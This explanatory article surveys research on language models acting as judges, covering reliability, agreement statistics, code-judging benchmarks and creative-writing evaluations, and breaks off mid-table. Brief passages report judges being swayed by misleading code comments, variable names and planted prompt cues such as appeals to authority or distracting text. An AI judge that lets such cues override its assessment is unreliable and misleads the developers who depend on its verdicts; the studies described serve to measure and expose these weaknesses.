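# Can language models judge subjective and creative work, and why do users distrust their scores?

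## How does a language model act as a judge, and what counts as reliable?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to assess work by a person or another model. Developers use LLM judges to compare chatbots, pick the best of several drafts, and produce scores for training other models. For that training, they also build reward models, which learn from human preferences how to score outputs. Universities have begun to test LLM judges on student work.

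People use language models as judges because human readers are slow and expensive when there are thousands of outputs to assess, and older automatic measures count the words or phrases a text shares with a reference answer. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that such counts often miss fluency, coherence and creativity. For example, two good short stories on the same theme may share hardly any phrases. A language model can be given its criteria in ordinary prose, so a new prompt is enough to turn a judge of translations into a judge of fiction, but this doesn't guarantee that it will judge fiction well.

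### One judgment, step by step

Suppose a writer asks a chatbot for a story of at most 800 words about two sisters clearing out their late father's garage. To find out how good the story is, the chatbot's developer sends a prompt to a language model acting as judge. Li and colleagues divide this prompt into four parts: the type of evaluation (score one piece, compare two, or rank a whole list), the criteria, the work itself and, optionally, a reference answer to compare it with. For a maths problem, the reference can be a worked solution. The garage story has no reference, so the judge must rely on the criteria and what it learned about fiction in training.

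The prompt also sets the format of the answer, because a program will usually read it before any person does. Much later work has followed the prompts in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). One of them tells the judge to be impartial, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to write a short explanation, and then to give a rating from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets. A few lines of code then extract the number, which is the parsed verdict. For structured physics questions, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) required only a single whole number in a fixed data format, with no accompanying reasoning.

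Parsing a judge's output can fail, and the failures can cluster on particular questions. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 210 short science answers, and 30 of its outputs did not yield a clean set of verdicts. All 30 came from three of the fifteen questions, and two of those questions lost every answer, so an average over the remaining 180 leaves those two out entirely.

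In pointwise scoring, the judge reads the garage story alone and returns a score, say 7. This takes only one call per story, and new stories can be added to the list at any time. But the judge has no fixed reference point for the 7. Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes, and warned that single grades may miss small differences between two answers.

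In pairwise comparison, the judge reads the garage story and a second story from the same prompt, then picks the better one or calls a tie. The format suits close calls, but it takes many comparisons, since ten stories make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. The verdict can also depend on which story comes first. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each comparison twice with the order swapped, and recorded a tie unless the same answer won both times.

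A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with a description of what earns each score. For the garage story, the criteria might be whether the sisters want different things, whether anything they find changes what happens next, and whether the ending grows out of the earlier scenes, each with a sentence describing a 1, a 3 and a 5. Zhu used a stricter kind, a checklist of ten claims per question, where the judge answers yes or no to each and the total is the score. A rubric shows which criteria earned points, but not whether they were the right criteria or how far a wonderful narrating voice should make up for a weak ending.

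Scoring texts individually and comparing them directly can give different results. Li and colleagues note that a text with a score of 5 may not beat a text with a score of 4 when the judge compares the two, and that preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A score therefore depends on the judge, the prompt and the format, and "the model gave it a 7" omits the prompt and the format.

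### A result, an explanation and feedback

Li and colleagues distinguish three things that a judge can return. The result is the score, rank or label, the explanation gives reasons for it, and the feedback suggests ways to improve the work. Their example of feedback on creative writing is advice on narrative flow or clarity. For the garage story, the result might be 7 out of 10. The explanation might be that the younger sister's grievance comes too late to matter, and the feedback might suggest mentioning the unpaid loan in the first scene and cutting the last paragraph. Feedback generally requires a more capable model, because the judge has to find both a fault and a change that would help.

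A scored judgment gives a verdict as a number, grade, rank or pass/fail. A suggestive judgment points to passages, problems or possible changes and leaves the verdict to the user. The same model can produce either kind from the same story, and the developer chooses which.

An explanation can make a result look better founded than it is. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. It chose the answer shown first, saying it was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics. When the order was reversed, it chose the other answer for nearly the same reasons. Either explanation would satisfy a reader who saw only that one. Li and colleagues say that asking for explanations mostly makes results more accurate and closer to human ones. That may well be true on average, but a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a particular verdict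 is right.

### Objective, subjective and personal tasks

How much a verdict can mean depends on the kind of task being judged. An objective task has an answer that anyone can check. On a subjective task, informed people can disagree about quality without anyone being wrong. The standard for a personal task is one person's taste, aims or situation.

Judging the garage story involves all three kinds of question. Whether it stays under 800 words is objective, and a word counter can check that better than any judge. Whether the ending is moving is subjective. Whether the story is suitable for the writer to read aloud at her father's memorial, in front of an aunt who has not spoken to the family in years, is personal. A judge that doesn't know about the aunt cannot answer that question, however well it judges prose. Computer code is closer to the objective end because developers can run it against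 tests, though some of its qualities, such as readability, are matters of taste.

A single score from 1 to 10 combines all of these parts. Two judges may give the story a 7 for opposite reasons, and a judge's excellent performance on the checkable parts can hide its poor judgment on the rest.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability, in the narrow sense, is how closely repeated or parallel judgments of the same work agree. Validity is how well a judgment measures the quality it is meant to measure. Someone who asks whether LLM judges are reliable usually wants to know both, but reliability is much easier to test because it takes only a second run.

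A judge that gave every story a 7 would be perfectly reliable but useless. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether judges change their verdicts when they should. Seven judges had to decide whether a claim went further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the wording, register or layout, which should not affect the verdict. Others changed the claim itself, for instance by turning an effect in one river basin into an effect in all basins, which should. Three human annotators classified the edits. The verdict stayed the same on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed on only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed it just 21% of the time. The researchers had set the cut-off between verdicts to keep the judges steady, and a looser setting would have caught more changes but produced more false alarms. Still,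 all seven judges would have passed a test of steadiness alone. The materials were factual claims, not fiction, but the same test can be applied to stories. A story's score should change if the scene that prepares the ending is cut, but not if the font is changed.

Bias can also make a judge repeatable. A judge that always picked the first answer would agree with itself perfectly. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 16 judges several times over the same pairs of answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, was the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself, but it also had the strongest tendency to choose by position. Its share of wins for the first-placed answer differed from half by 0.192, compared with 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6. The larger recent models mostly showed much less position bias, but a high repeatability score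 does not rule it out.

Low reliability limits how well a single score can measure a story's quality. If the same story gets a 4 on Monday and a 9 on Tuesday, neither score can be a good measure of it, although an average over many runs might be.

To test a model's validity as a judge of creative work, researchers nearly always compare it with human readers. Yeadon and colleagues caution that agreement with human marks is evidence relative to those marks and does not show that the marks themselves measure the right thing. The comparison is even weaker when the readers disagree among themselves.

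### How researchers measure agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to grasp and easy to inflate, because raters who both say "good" most of the time will often coincide by luck. Take two raters and 100 stories. Each rater calls 80 of the stories good, and they agree on 80 of the 100. The counts must then be these:

| | Second rater: good | Second rater: not good |
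|---|---|---|
| First rater: good | 70 | 10 |
| First rater: not good | 10 | 10 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, explains chance agreement by imagining that each rater tosses a coin weighted to that rater's own habits. Here both coins land on "good" 80% of the time. They coincide on "good" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and on "not good" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which makes 68% in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

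kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each rater had called only half the stories good, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with similar figures, 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59. For grades on an ordered scale, weighted kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 3 against a 9.

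Rank correlation measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the works, regardless of the size of their scores. The two common measures, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients, run from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order. Spearman's uses the difference between each work's two ranks. Kendall's subtracts the number of pairs the raters order oppositely from the number they order the same way, then divides by the total number of pairs. If a reader and a judge rank five stories identically except for swapping two neighbours, they agree on nine of the ten pairs, so Kendall's coefficient is 0.8 and Spearman's is 0.9. A variant of Kendall's called tau-b allows for ties, such as when a judge gives half the stories a 7. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses tau-b to compare judges with human readers of short stories.

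Order matters because scores can look right while the order is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues give the example of five essays with marks of 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives the same five marks in reverse has the right average and spread, but a Spearman correlation of −1. In their own data, five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked short physics essays out of 100. Without sample essays, the models' average errors ranged from 9.6 to 25.1 marks. Adding sample essays with their human marks to the prompt reduced the errors to between 3.0 and 5.9, but agreement with the human order stayed near zero. The samples helped the models give marks in the usual human range, but not rank the essays as the human markers did. The human markers hardly agreed on the order themselves, so there was little for a model to match.

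Intraclass correlation is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the works rather than from differences between raters or noise. It has two versions, consistency and absolute agreement, and a uniformly harsh rater lowers only the second. If a reader gives five stories 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and a judge scores each story two points lower, consistency is a perfect 1 but absolute agreement is 0.56. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, because a gap between them reveals this kind of systematic bias.

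A judge can do well on one measure of reliability and fail another. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges correlated with human scores at 0.80 or better, but only 27 reached the top tier when measured by kappa. Measured reliability also depends on the works being judged. Zhu calculated a reliability coefficient of 0.52 from the judge's checklist verdicts and the same figure from flawless verdicts on the same answers. In simulations that held the judge's error rate fixed, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. A low coefficient may therefore mean that the judge is poor or that the works are similar in quality.

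### What MT-Bench found in 2023

The best-known figure in the field is that LLM judges agree with people more than 80% of the time. It comes from Zheng and colleagues' benchmark MT-Bench, which has 80 questions for chatbots, each with a follow-up, divided equally among eight categories covering writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. One writing task asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human verdict in 85% of cases, and two humans agreed with each other in 81%.

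That result was striking for its time, but it concerned general chatbot help. Writing was one of eight categories, and the judge weighed creativity together with accuracy and relevance in a single verdict. Many of the comparisons were also easy because the six models ranged widely in ability, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant. Agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones.

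Ties also make a large difference. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time, and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time. Random verdicts would agree a third of the time, so 66% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.49. Newer judges have similar kappas. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026 on MT-Bench, and found agreement of 79% to 85% with ties excluded and kappas of 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap between the percentages and the kappas to chance agreement, but they estimate chance agreement at one third, and at that rate 85% would still give a kappa of about 0.78. Most of the gap probably comes from the ties, which the percentages exclude.

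A judge's agreement with the labels seems to depend more on what the labels record than on the age of the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, and 0.88 on JudgeBench, where the labels mark which answer is correct.

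## How well do judges assess work that can be checked, such as code?

Code ought to suit LLM judges well, because a computer can check whether a program works. For example, if a chatbot writes a function to return the second-largest number in a list, a test can run it on 3, 9 and 5 and check that it returns 5. If a judge approves the function but the test fails, the judge was wrong, and no panel of readers is needed to establish that. Researchers can therefore count a judge's mistakes on code, which they cannot do for the ending of the garage story.

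Being able to run code makes a judge's verdicts easier to check but doesn't make them more accurate. A judge that only reads the code has to predict what it will do, and can be wrong. Most studies test judges this way because developers want verdicts on code that has no tests yet, or on more programs than they can practically run.

### Picking the program that works

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started from 1,055 competitive programming problems. Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote solutions, which the researchers counted as good if they passed all of the problem's tests and bad otherwise. The judge then received one of each and had to pick the good one, with no ties allowed. The full set has 5,352 pairs covering three tasks: writing code, repairing it, and writing tests. Every pair appeared in both orders, and guessing would score 50%.

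These are the results for five of the 26 judges, in percent correct:

| Judge | Writing code | Repairing code | Writing tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 85 | 79 | 82 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79 | 83 | 77 | 80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 71 | 72 | 54 | 66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58 | 66 | 53 | 59 |
| Prometheus 14B | 59 | 63 | 49 | 57 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score of the 26 judges. Models that reason at length before answering did far better than the rest. Qwen3 8B, a small model of this kind, beat Prometheus 14B, which was trained specifically to judge. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so today's models would probably score higher.

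Gemini 2.5 Pro picked correctly in 99% of the easy code-writing pairs and 62% of the hard ones. Jiang and colleagues classed a pair as hard when many of the strongest judges got it wrong, which explains part of the drop.

Developers often want to find a working program among several drafts, which is harder than choosing between two. In a second experiment, a judge succeeded only if it preferred a correct program to every incorrect one in a batch of five. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 82% of the time on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 42% of the time on its own. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate on the same two sets also fell, from 73% to 44%, so self-preference is probably not the main reason. A stronger programmer's mistakes are likely to be subtler, which would make them harder for a judge to catch.

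When judges compared two programs, swapping the order changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to favour the second program, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent. Stronger judges still show some of this position bias, according to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026).

Pointwise scoring avoids the problem of order but produces many ties. When ten open models scored a working program and a faulty one separately from 1 to 5, they gave both the same score about half the time. One of the models, QwQ-32B, was right in 86% of the pairs where its scores differed, compared with 77% of all pairs when it compared programs directly, probably because many of the difficult pairs were tied. When both programs got a 4, the judge often couldn't tell which one worked.

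### Comments, names and hints

Comments in code can make a judge more or less accurate. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, removing the comments lowered average accuracy by about one point, so honest comments help a little. In the version of the work published a year later, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that every judge was sensitive to misleading comments and to variable names, neither of which affects what a program does. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) gives an example in which a judge correctly rejects a faulty program, then accepts it after a superficial change.

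The prompt can also sway a judge. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) kept the programs unchanged and added cues to the judge's instructions, such as an appeal to authority or a piece of distracting text. The distracting text cut one GPT-based judge's accuracy in assessing test-writing from 77% to 63%. Accuracy rose when a cue favoured the correct program and fell when it favoured the wrong one, so a prompt that happens to favour the correct program can make a judge look more accurate than it is.

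### Wrong code that looks right

A judge's errors on code are often lopsided. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) asked eight models whether 2,686 Java and Python functions were correct, then compared the answers with test results. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, yet it approved half of the incorrect functions.

Crupi and colleagues also had models rate short descriptions of what a function does, a task that has no tests. Three people scored each of 1,163 summaries for content, conciseness and readability. GPT-4-turbo agreed with them moderately well, and the researchers considered it better at this than at judging code. The two results are on different scales, so the comparison is loose, but code seems to have been harder to judge even though it has a right answer. Most of a summary's faults can be seen by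 reading it, but reading a program may not be enough because some faults appear only when it runs.

A somewhat newer judge showed the same weakness. In *DevBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 450 code completions for relevance and helpfulness. Its score differed from the average human score by more than two points on 50 of them, and was higher in 31 of those cases. The researchers say this happened because the judge could not run the code and gave credit to plausible but buggy completions, so they report test results alongside its scores.

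### What the judge needs to see

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (Amin, Watanobe and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent judges on a programming contest in Japan. Fifteen participants, free to use any AI tools, made 517 attempts at 13 problems, and the contest's system accepted 158 of them. The organisers had kept the problems secret until the contest began, so the judges could not have learned the answers in training. Four models read each attempt and estimated the probability that the system had accepted it.

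The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen accepted attempt received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen rejected one. On this measure, called ROC-AUC, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 0.92, GPT-5.2 0.82, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.77 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.70. DeepSeek took about 80 seconds per attempt, while GPT-5.2 and Claude took less than three seconds. Differences in how long each model reasoned may therefore explain much of the ranking, which would fit the results on CodeJudgeBench.

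In an earlier run, the judges received only an identifier for each problem instead of its text. This was like checking the second-largest-number function without having seen the request. For the list 9, 9, 5, the right answer is 9 if repeats count and 5 if they don't, and a judge can't tell from the code alone which the programmer wanted. With the full problem statement, ROC-AUC rose by 0.13 for Gemini and by 0.30 for GPT-5.2. The new run also included more relevant extracts from the participants' chats with their AI tools, but three of the four judges clearly improved even without any extracts.

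The statement also changed which attempts the judges rated highly. For the three judges whose model had not changed, the old and new rankings correlated at only 0.26. The earlier run had still produced well-formed probabilities throughout, so a reader could not have told from the output's format that the judges lacked information they needed.

Even with the statement, some of the probabilities were much too high. Only 40% to 50% of the attempts that Gemini or Claude rated above 85% had been accepted in the contest. Gemini gave more than a third of all attempts a probability of exactly 100%.

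Amin and colleagues then planted single bugs in programs that the contest had accepted, for instance by making a loop stop one step early. As a control, they made harmless edits such as adding a comment. Counting only programs that the judge had originally rated at 0.5 or above, Claude noticeably lowered its estimate for 69% of the bugs and 1 of the 129 harmless edits. DeepSeek caught 76% of the bugs but also marked down 15% of the harmless edits. Claude was therefore the least likely of the four judges to raise a false alarm, although it was the weakest at ranking real attempts. GPT-5.2 often misjudged the unedited programs, rating 75 of the 134 below 0.5 even though they all worked.

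### Judges that run the code

A judge with access to a computer can run the function on 9, 9, 5 instead of predicting what it returns. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing number of judges that gather evidence before deciding, by running programs, inspecting files or searching the web. The argument for them is that the text an ordinary judge reads may not show how a patch affects a running system.

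Judges that can run code have so far shown uneven gains over judges that only reason. A paper by You et al. compares TIR-Judge, a small judge that can use tools such as code execution, with three small judges that only reason. On the code questions in the RM-Bench benchmark, TIR-Judge scored 69% and the others about 56%. On the code questions in JudgeBench, it scored 71%, about the same as the best of the three. The judges are built on different underlying models, so neither comparison isolates the effect of running code.

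Adding steps to a judgment does not by itself add evidence. *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (Aly, Assaf and Kobti, 2026) tested a published checking procedure on pairs of programs from CodeJudgeBench. One agent formed an opinion of each program, a second broke that opinion into claims, and a third checked the claims without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The program with more surviving claims won. This procedure picked the right program 21% of the time. The same Qwen3 models were right 73% of the time when asked directly which program was better.

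Most of the failures were ties. The checker could consult only the problem and the program, and it agreed with 81% of the claims put to it. The procedure used the same questions for both programs in 77% of comparisons. Aly and colleagues conclude that evidence must be independent of the answer under review and differ between the two candidates. Running both programs on an input that exposes the bug would meet both conditions.

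Some developers therefore use the judge only for qualities that can't be measured automatically. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026) evaluates programs written with PETSc, a library for scientific computing. It measures correctness and performance by running the code, and GPT-5.2 scores only the more subjective aspects of quality, which count for less than half of the marks. GPT-5.2 was also one of the three models tested and came last, so any leniency towards its own code was too small to raise it above the other two.

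### When the tests are wrong

The tests used to check code can themselves contain mistakes. Before using a set of 460 programming problems, Crupi and colleagues ran the official solution to each one and found that 59 failed their own tests. For another 27 problems, a function that did nothing useful passed. The researchers dropped all 86 problems, nearly a fifth of the set. Had they kept them, a judge would have lost marks for correctly rejecting a useless function.

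Widely used benchmarks have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real bugs in open-source projects and grades the fixes with tests. OpenAI said in February 2026 that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions. This can happen when a test requires a detail that the request left open. For example, if a programmer asks for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list without saying how to treat repeats, a test that requires 5 for the list 9, 9, 5 will reject a reasonable function that returns 9.

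Even good tests miss much of what matters to a software team. A change can pass all of them and still duplicate existing code, ignore the project's conventions, or be too tangled for anyone to risk changing later. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, therefore grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them into the project. This standard is closer to the decision a team faces, but it also reintroduces the need for taste and knowledge of the project.

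### What developers prefer

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well thirteen judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, could predict which of two AI suggestions a developer chose. The researchers collected real choices in three settings: completing code in an editor, editing existing code on instruction, and chatting about code. Even after they discarded every verdict that flipped when the order of the suggestions changed, the best judge in each setting was right only 68% of the time for completion, 56% for editing and 67% for chat.

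The majority view of human annotators was also an imperfect predictor, matching the original developer's choice 83%, 67% and 70% of the time on samples of 30 examples per setting. With samples this small, only the gap for code completion looks large enough to be meaningful.

Some questions about code are subjective, and some of the disagreements between judges and developers on them followed a pattern. In code completion, judges gave too much weight to whether the logic worked and too little to clarity. In chat, they preferred longer explanations than developers did. Mittal and colleagues matched 11 of their themes to established criteria of software quality, such as formatting and robustness, and found that judges disagreed with developers on six of them.

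Using several judges can make scores steadier. Snorkel AI (2026), which runs a coding benchmark with LLM judges for rubric items and "taste", now averages scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It reports that the scores are more consistent between runs and agree with human experts about as well as before.

### Which tasks suit a judge

Judges thus succeed on some coding tasks and fail on others, depending partly on how many answers would be acceptable. *WebCompass* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5's judgments of 200 pieces of web code with human judgments and found correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. Two smaller Claude models had lower correlations, but all three agreed more closely with people on edits and repairs than on pages built from scratch. There are fewer good ways to fix a stated fault than to build a new page.

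Judges probably also do better when they have something definite to look for. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether reviewers' reports had found the flaw in a piece of code. They gave the same verdict on 96.9% of 2,143 reports. Two models from one company may share mistakes, so their agreement is evidence of consistency more than of accuracy.

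A larger model may not be enough to ensure accurate judgments when there is no correct answer to compare against. *AgentJudgeBench* tests how well judges can tell whether AI agents have called the right software tools correctly. On hard requests with no reference answer, judges of every size levelled off at 77% to 82% accuracy. A structured rubric improved agreement by up to 6.5 points, but supplying the correct answer sometimes lowered it.

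A judge is most reliable when it has the whole request, few answers would satisfy that request, and it can test the work without relying on the author's account of it. People also need to be able to check a sample of its verdicts. Many tasks outside programming meet these conditions, such as confirming that a translated contract keeps every date and sum of money.

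## How closely do judges match human readers of creative work?

Studies comparing judges' verdicts on creative work with people's have found anything from no relationship to a correlation of 0.87. Much of the difference comes from who supplied the human verdicts and how much the works varied in quality.

### Scoring one story at a time

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi ran one of the most recent tests in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, published in August 2026. They took 100 human-written stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post story ideas for others to write. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote another 100 stories from different prompts on the same forum. The 115 readers, who ranged from professors to people with no connection to a university, gave 441 ratings, about two per story. They scored 11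 qualities from 1 to 5, including surprise, originality, elaboration (richness of detail) and overall creativity.

The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. It scored each quality in a separate call, because in early trials a single call for all 11 produced scores that rose and fell together. Neither the readers nor the judge was told which stories came from models.

The readers saw little difference between the two groups. For creativity, they gave the human stories an average of 3.16 and the AI stories 3.27, a gap that chance could easily explain. The judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5. It also gave every AI story full marks for originality, fluency, effectiveness, elaboration and value, so a developer could not have used these scores to find the best of those 100 stories.

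The judge's scores for the human stories varied more, so the researchers could compare its ranking with the readers'. Kendall's tau-b was 0.31 for elaboration, the highest of the 11 coefficients. It was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, which is about what guessing would give. If there were no ties, a coefficient of 0.23 would mean that the judge and the readers put about 62% of story pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing.

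Some of this mismatch probably comes from how the human ratings were collected. Each story's average came from two ratings, so it was noisy, which lowers any correlation with it. Also, 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers, and the human stories were available in an Italian version by Gemini 3 Pro. Readers who chose that version saw human plots in a model's prose, which may have made the human and AI stories look more alike. But noisy ratings cannot explain why the judge gave all the AI stories the same top mark. Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge, which was well behind the best models of 2026, so the size of the effect may differ for other judges.

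LLM judges don't always prefer AI stories. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, had an LLM judge score 150 film plots by people and 150 by models. The human plots averaged 2.69 out of 5 and the AI plots 2.02. The researchers had labelled all the human plots creative and all the AI plots uncreative, because earlier work had found the AI plots less varied and worse paced. When people checked a sample of 30 pairs from each of the study's datasets, they agreed with the study's labels 73% of the time. The same method failed to separate research papers that a machine learning conference had accepted, which averaged 2.84, from rejected papers of similar soundness and presentation, which averaged 2.85.

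A study with more readers per text and more judges found a similar pattern across qualities to the one in the story ratings. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had five people rate 200 Persian literary texts, many only a sentence long. One compares a beloved's memory to a flag of peace amid rioting thoughts. Half the texts were by people and half by GPT-3.5. Seven judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered the same questionnaire as the human raters. These are the average Spearman correlations between the judges and the raters:

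| Quality | Texts by people | Texts by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Overall creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Fluency (variety of ideas) | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The judges' scores matched human ratings moderately well on originality and detail, but hardly at all on attractiveness. Adding scored examples to the prompt, letting three judges vote, or having several judges debate did not consistently improve the match. Modarres and colleagues also built simple measures from word statistics, such as how varied the vocabulary was. These matched or beat the best judge on originality, fluency and elaboration. A judge may therefore need little literary understanding to reach a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 on these qualities.

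### Choosing the better of two texts

Other researchers use pairwise comparison. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. The genres include fiction, poetry, advertising, speeches and practical documents such as product manuals.

To test taste alone, the researchers tried to remove faults that any careful reader could point to. Twenty models wrote several answers to each prompt, and an automatic filter discarded about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Eleven trained evaluators then scored answers from 0 (useless) to 3 (good enough to publish). The researchers kept a pair of answers only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too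 different.

On these pairs, 14 judges averaged 53.9%, barely better than guessing, but their scores varied widely. In English, Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 69%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 66%, Claude 4 Opus 61% and OpenAI's o3 48%. With 1,200 pairs, 69% is too high to be luck. ByteDance makes Doubao and its researchers helped build the benchmark, but Gemini scored nearly as high. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others, although they do better on code.

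Ying and colleagues also tested seven reward models. Four output only a number, and these averaged 52.7%. The other three wrote out their reasoning before giving a preference, and the best of them, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The researchers conclude that written reasoning helps. But the other two reasoning models scored only 57% and 63% in English, so the result is better evidence for that one model than for written reasoning in general. The figures for the number-only models also need some caution, because two of them have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

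The attempt to remove objective differences was probably also incomplete. The winning English texts varied in length about three times as much as the losing ones, so length may still have helped judges identify some winners. Results also varied widely by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the preferred English poem 80% of the time but the preferred script only 35% of the time. The percentages suggest that each of these two genres had only about two dozen pairs, so part of the difference may be noise. But 13 of the 14 judges did worse than chance on English scripts, which is harder to explain as noise.

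Scores were higher when the human verdict came from a crowd. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used votes on WritingPrompts, where readers upvote stories they like. Votes are a rough guide to quality because earlier stories have more time to collect them and popular threads attract more readers. The researchers therefore paired stories only if they were written for the same prompt and the one with more votes had appeared later. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs whose totals differed by less than 25%. The longer story still won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 2,480 pairs for testing and 43,827 for training.

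In one pair, the task was to write a story with a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. In the winning story, a singer opens a velvet curtain, fills a hall with her voice and bows to applause, then opens the microphone and pours out shampoo. In the losing story, Satan kills God and smears the blood over the walls of an asylum. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs themselves and found that winners often had an unexpected twist or a good joke, while many losers felt dry.

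The best judge without special training was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 73%. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 70%, and small open models just under 60%. The researchers then trained their own reward models on the Reddit pairs, and the two best reached 78%. One of these uses the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each story a score and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that readers prefer one story to the other:

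P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Training adjusts the scores so that stories with more votes get higher ones. This worked well with a model of only 8 billion parameters, which beat far larger commercial judges. A similar reward model that wrote out its reasoning first did worse, at 72%, which contradicts Ying and colleagues' conclusion. Reasoning before a verdict evidently does not consistently help in judging creative work.

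Even the 78% figure only measures how well a judge predicts Reddit votes. In some prompts, Fein and colleagues explicitly told the judge to guess which story got more upvotes. To see whether the trained model had learned something more general, they used it to rank new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, then showed 46 paid readers the highest- and lowest-ranked stories for each of 40 prompts. The readers chose the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time. This is a weak result because the model had rated these two stories furthest apart.

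### When experts set the answer

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, relied mainly on people with professional experience of writing. Their Writing Quality Benchmark combines five sets of pairs, 4,729 in all, and experts supplied the verdicts for four of them. The researchers also trained a reward model on about 1,000 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, with the edited version counting as the better one. These are the results in percent correct, along with those of Pangram, a program that only detects AI text and knows nothing about quality:

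| Pairs | GPT-4o | o3 | Pangram | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
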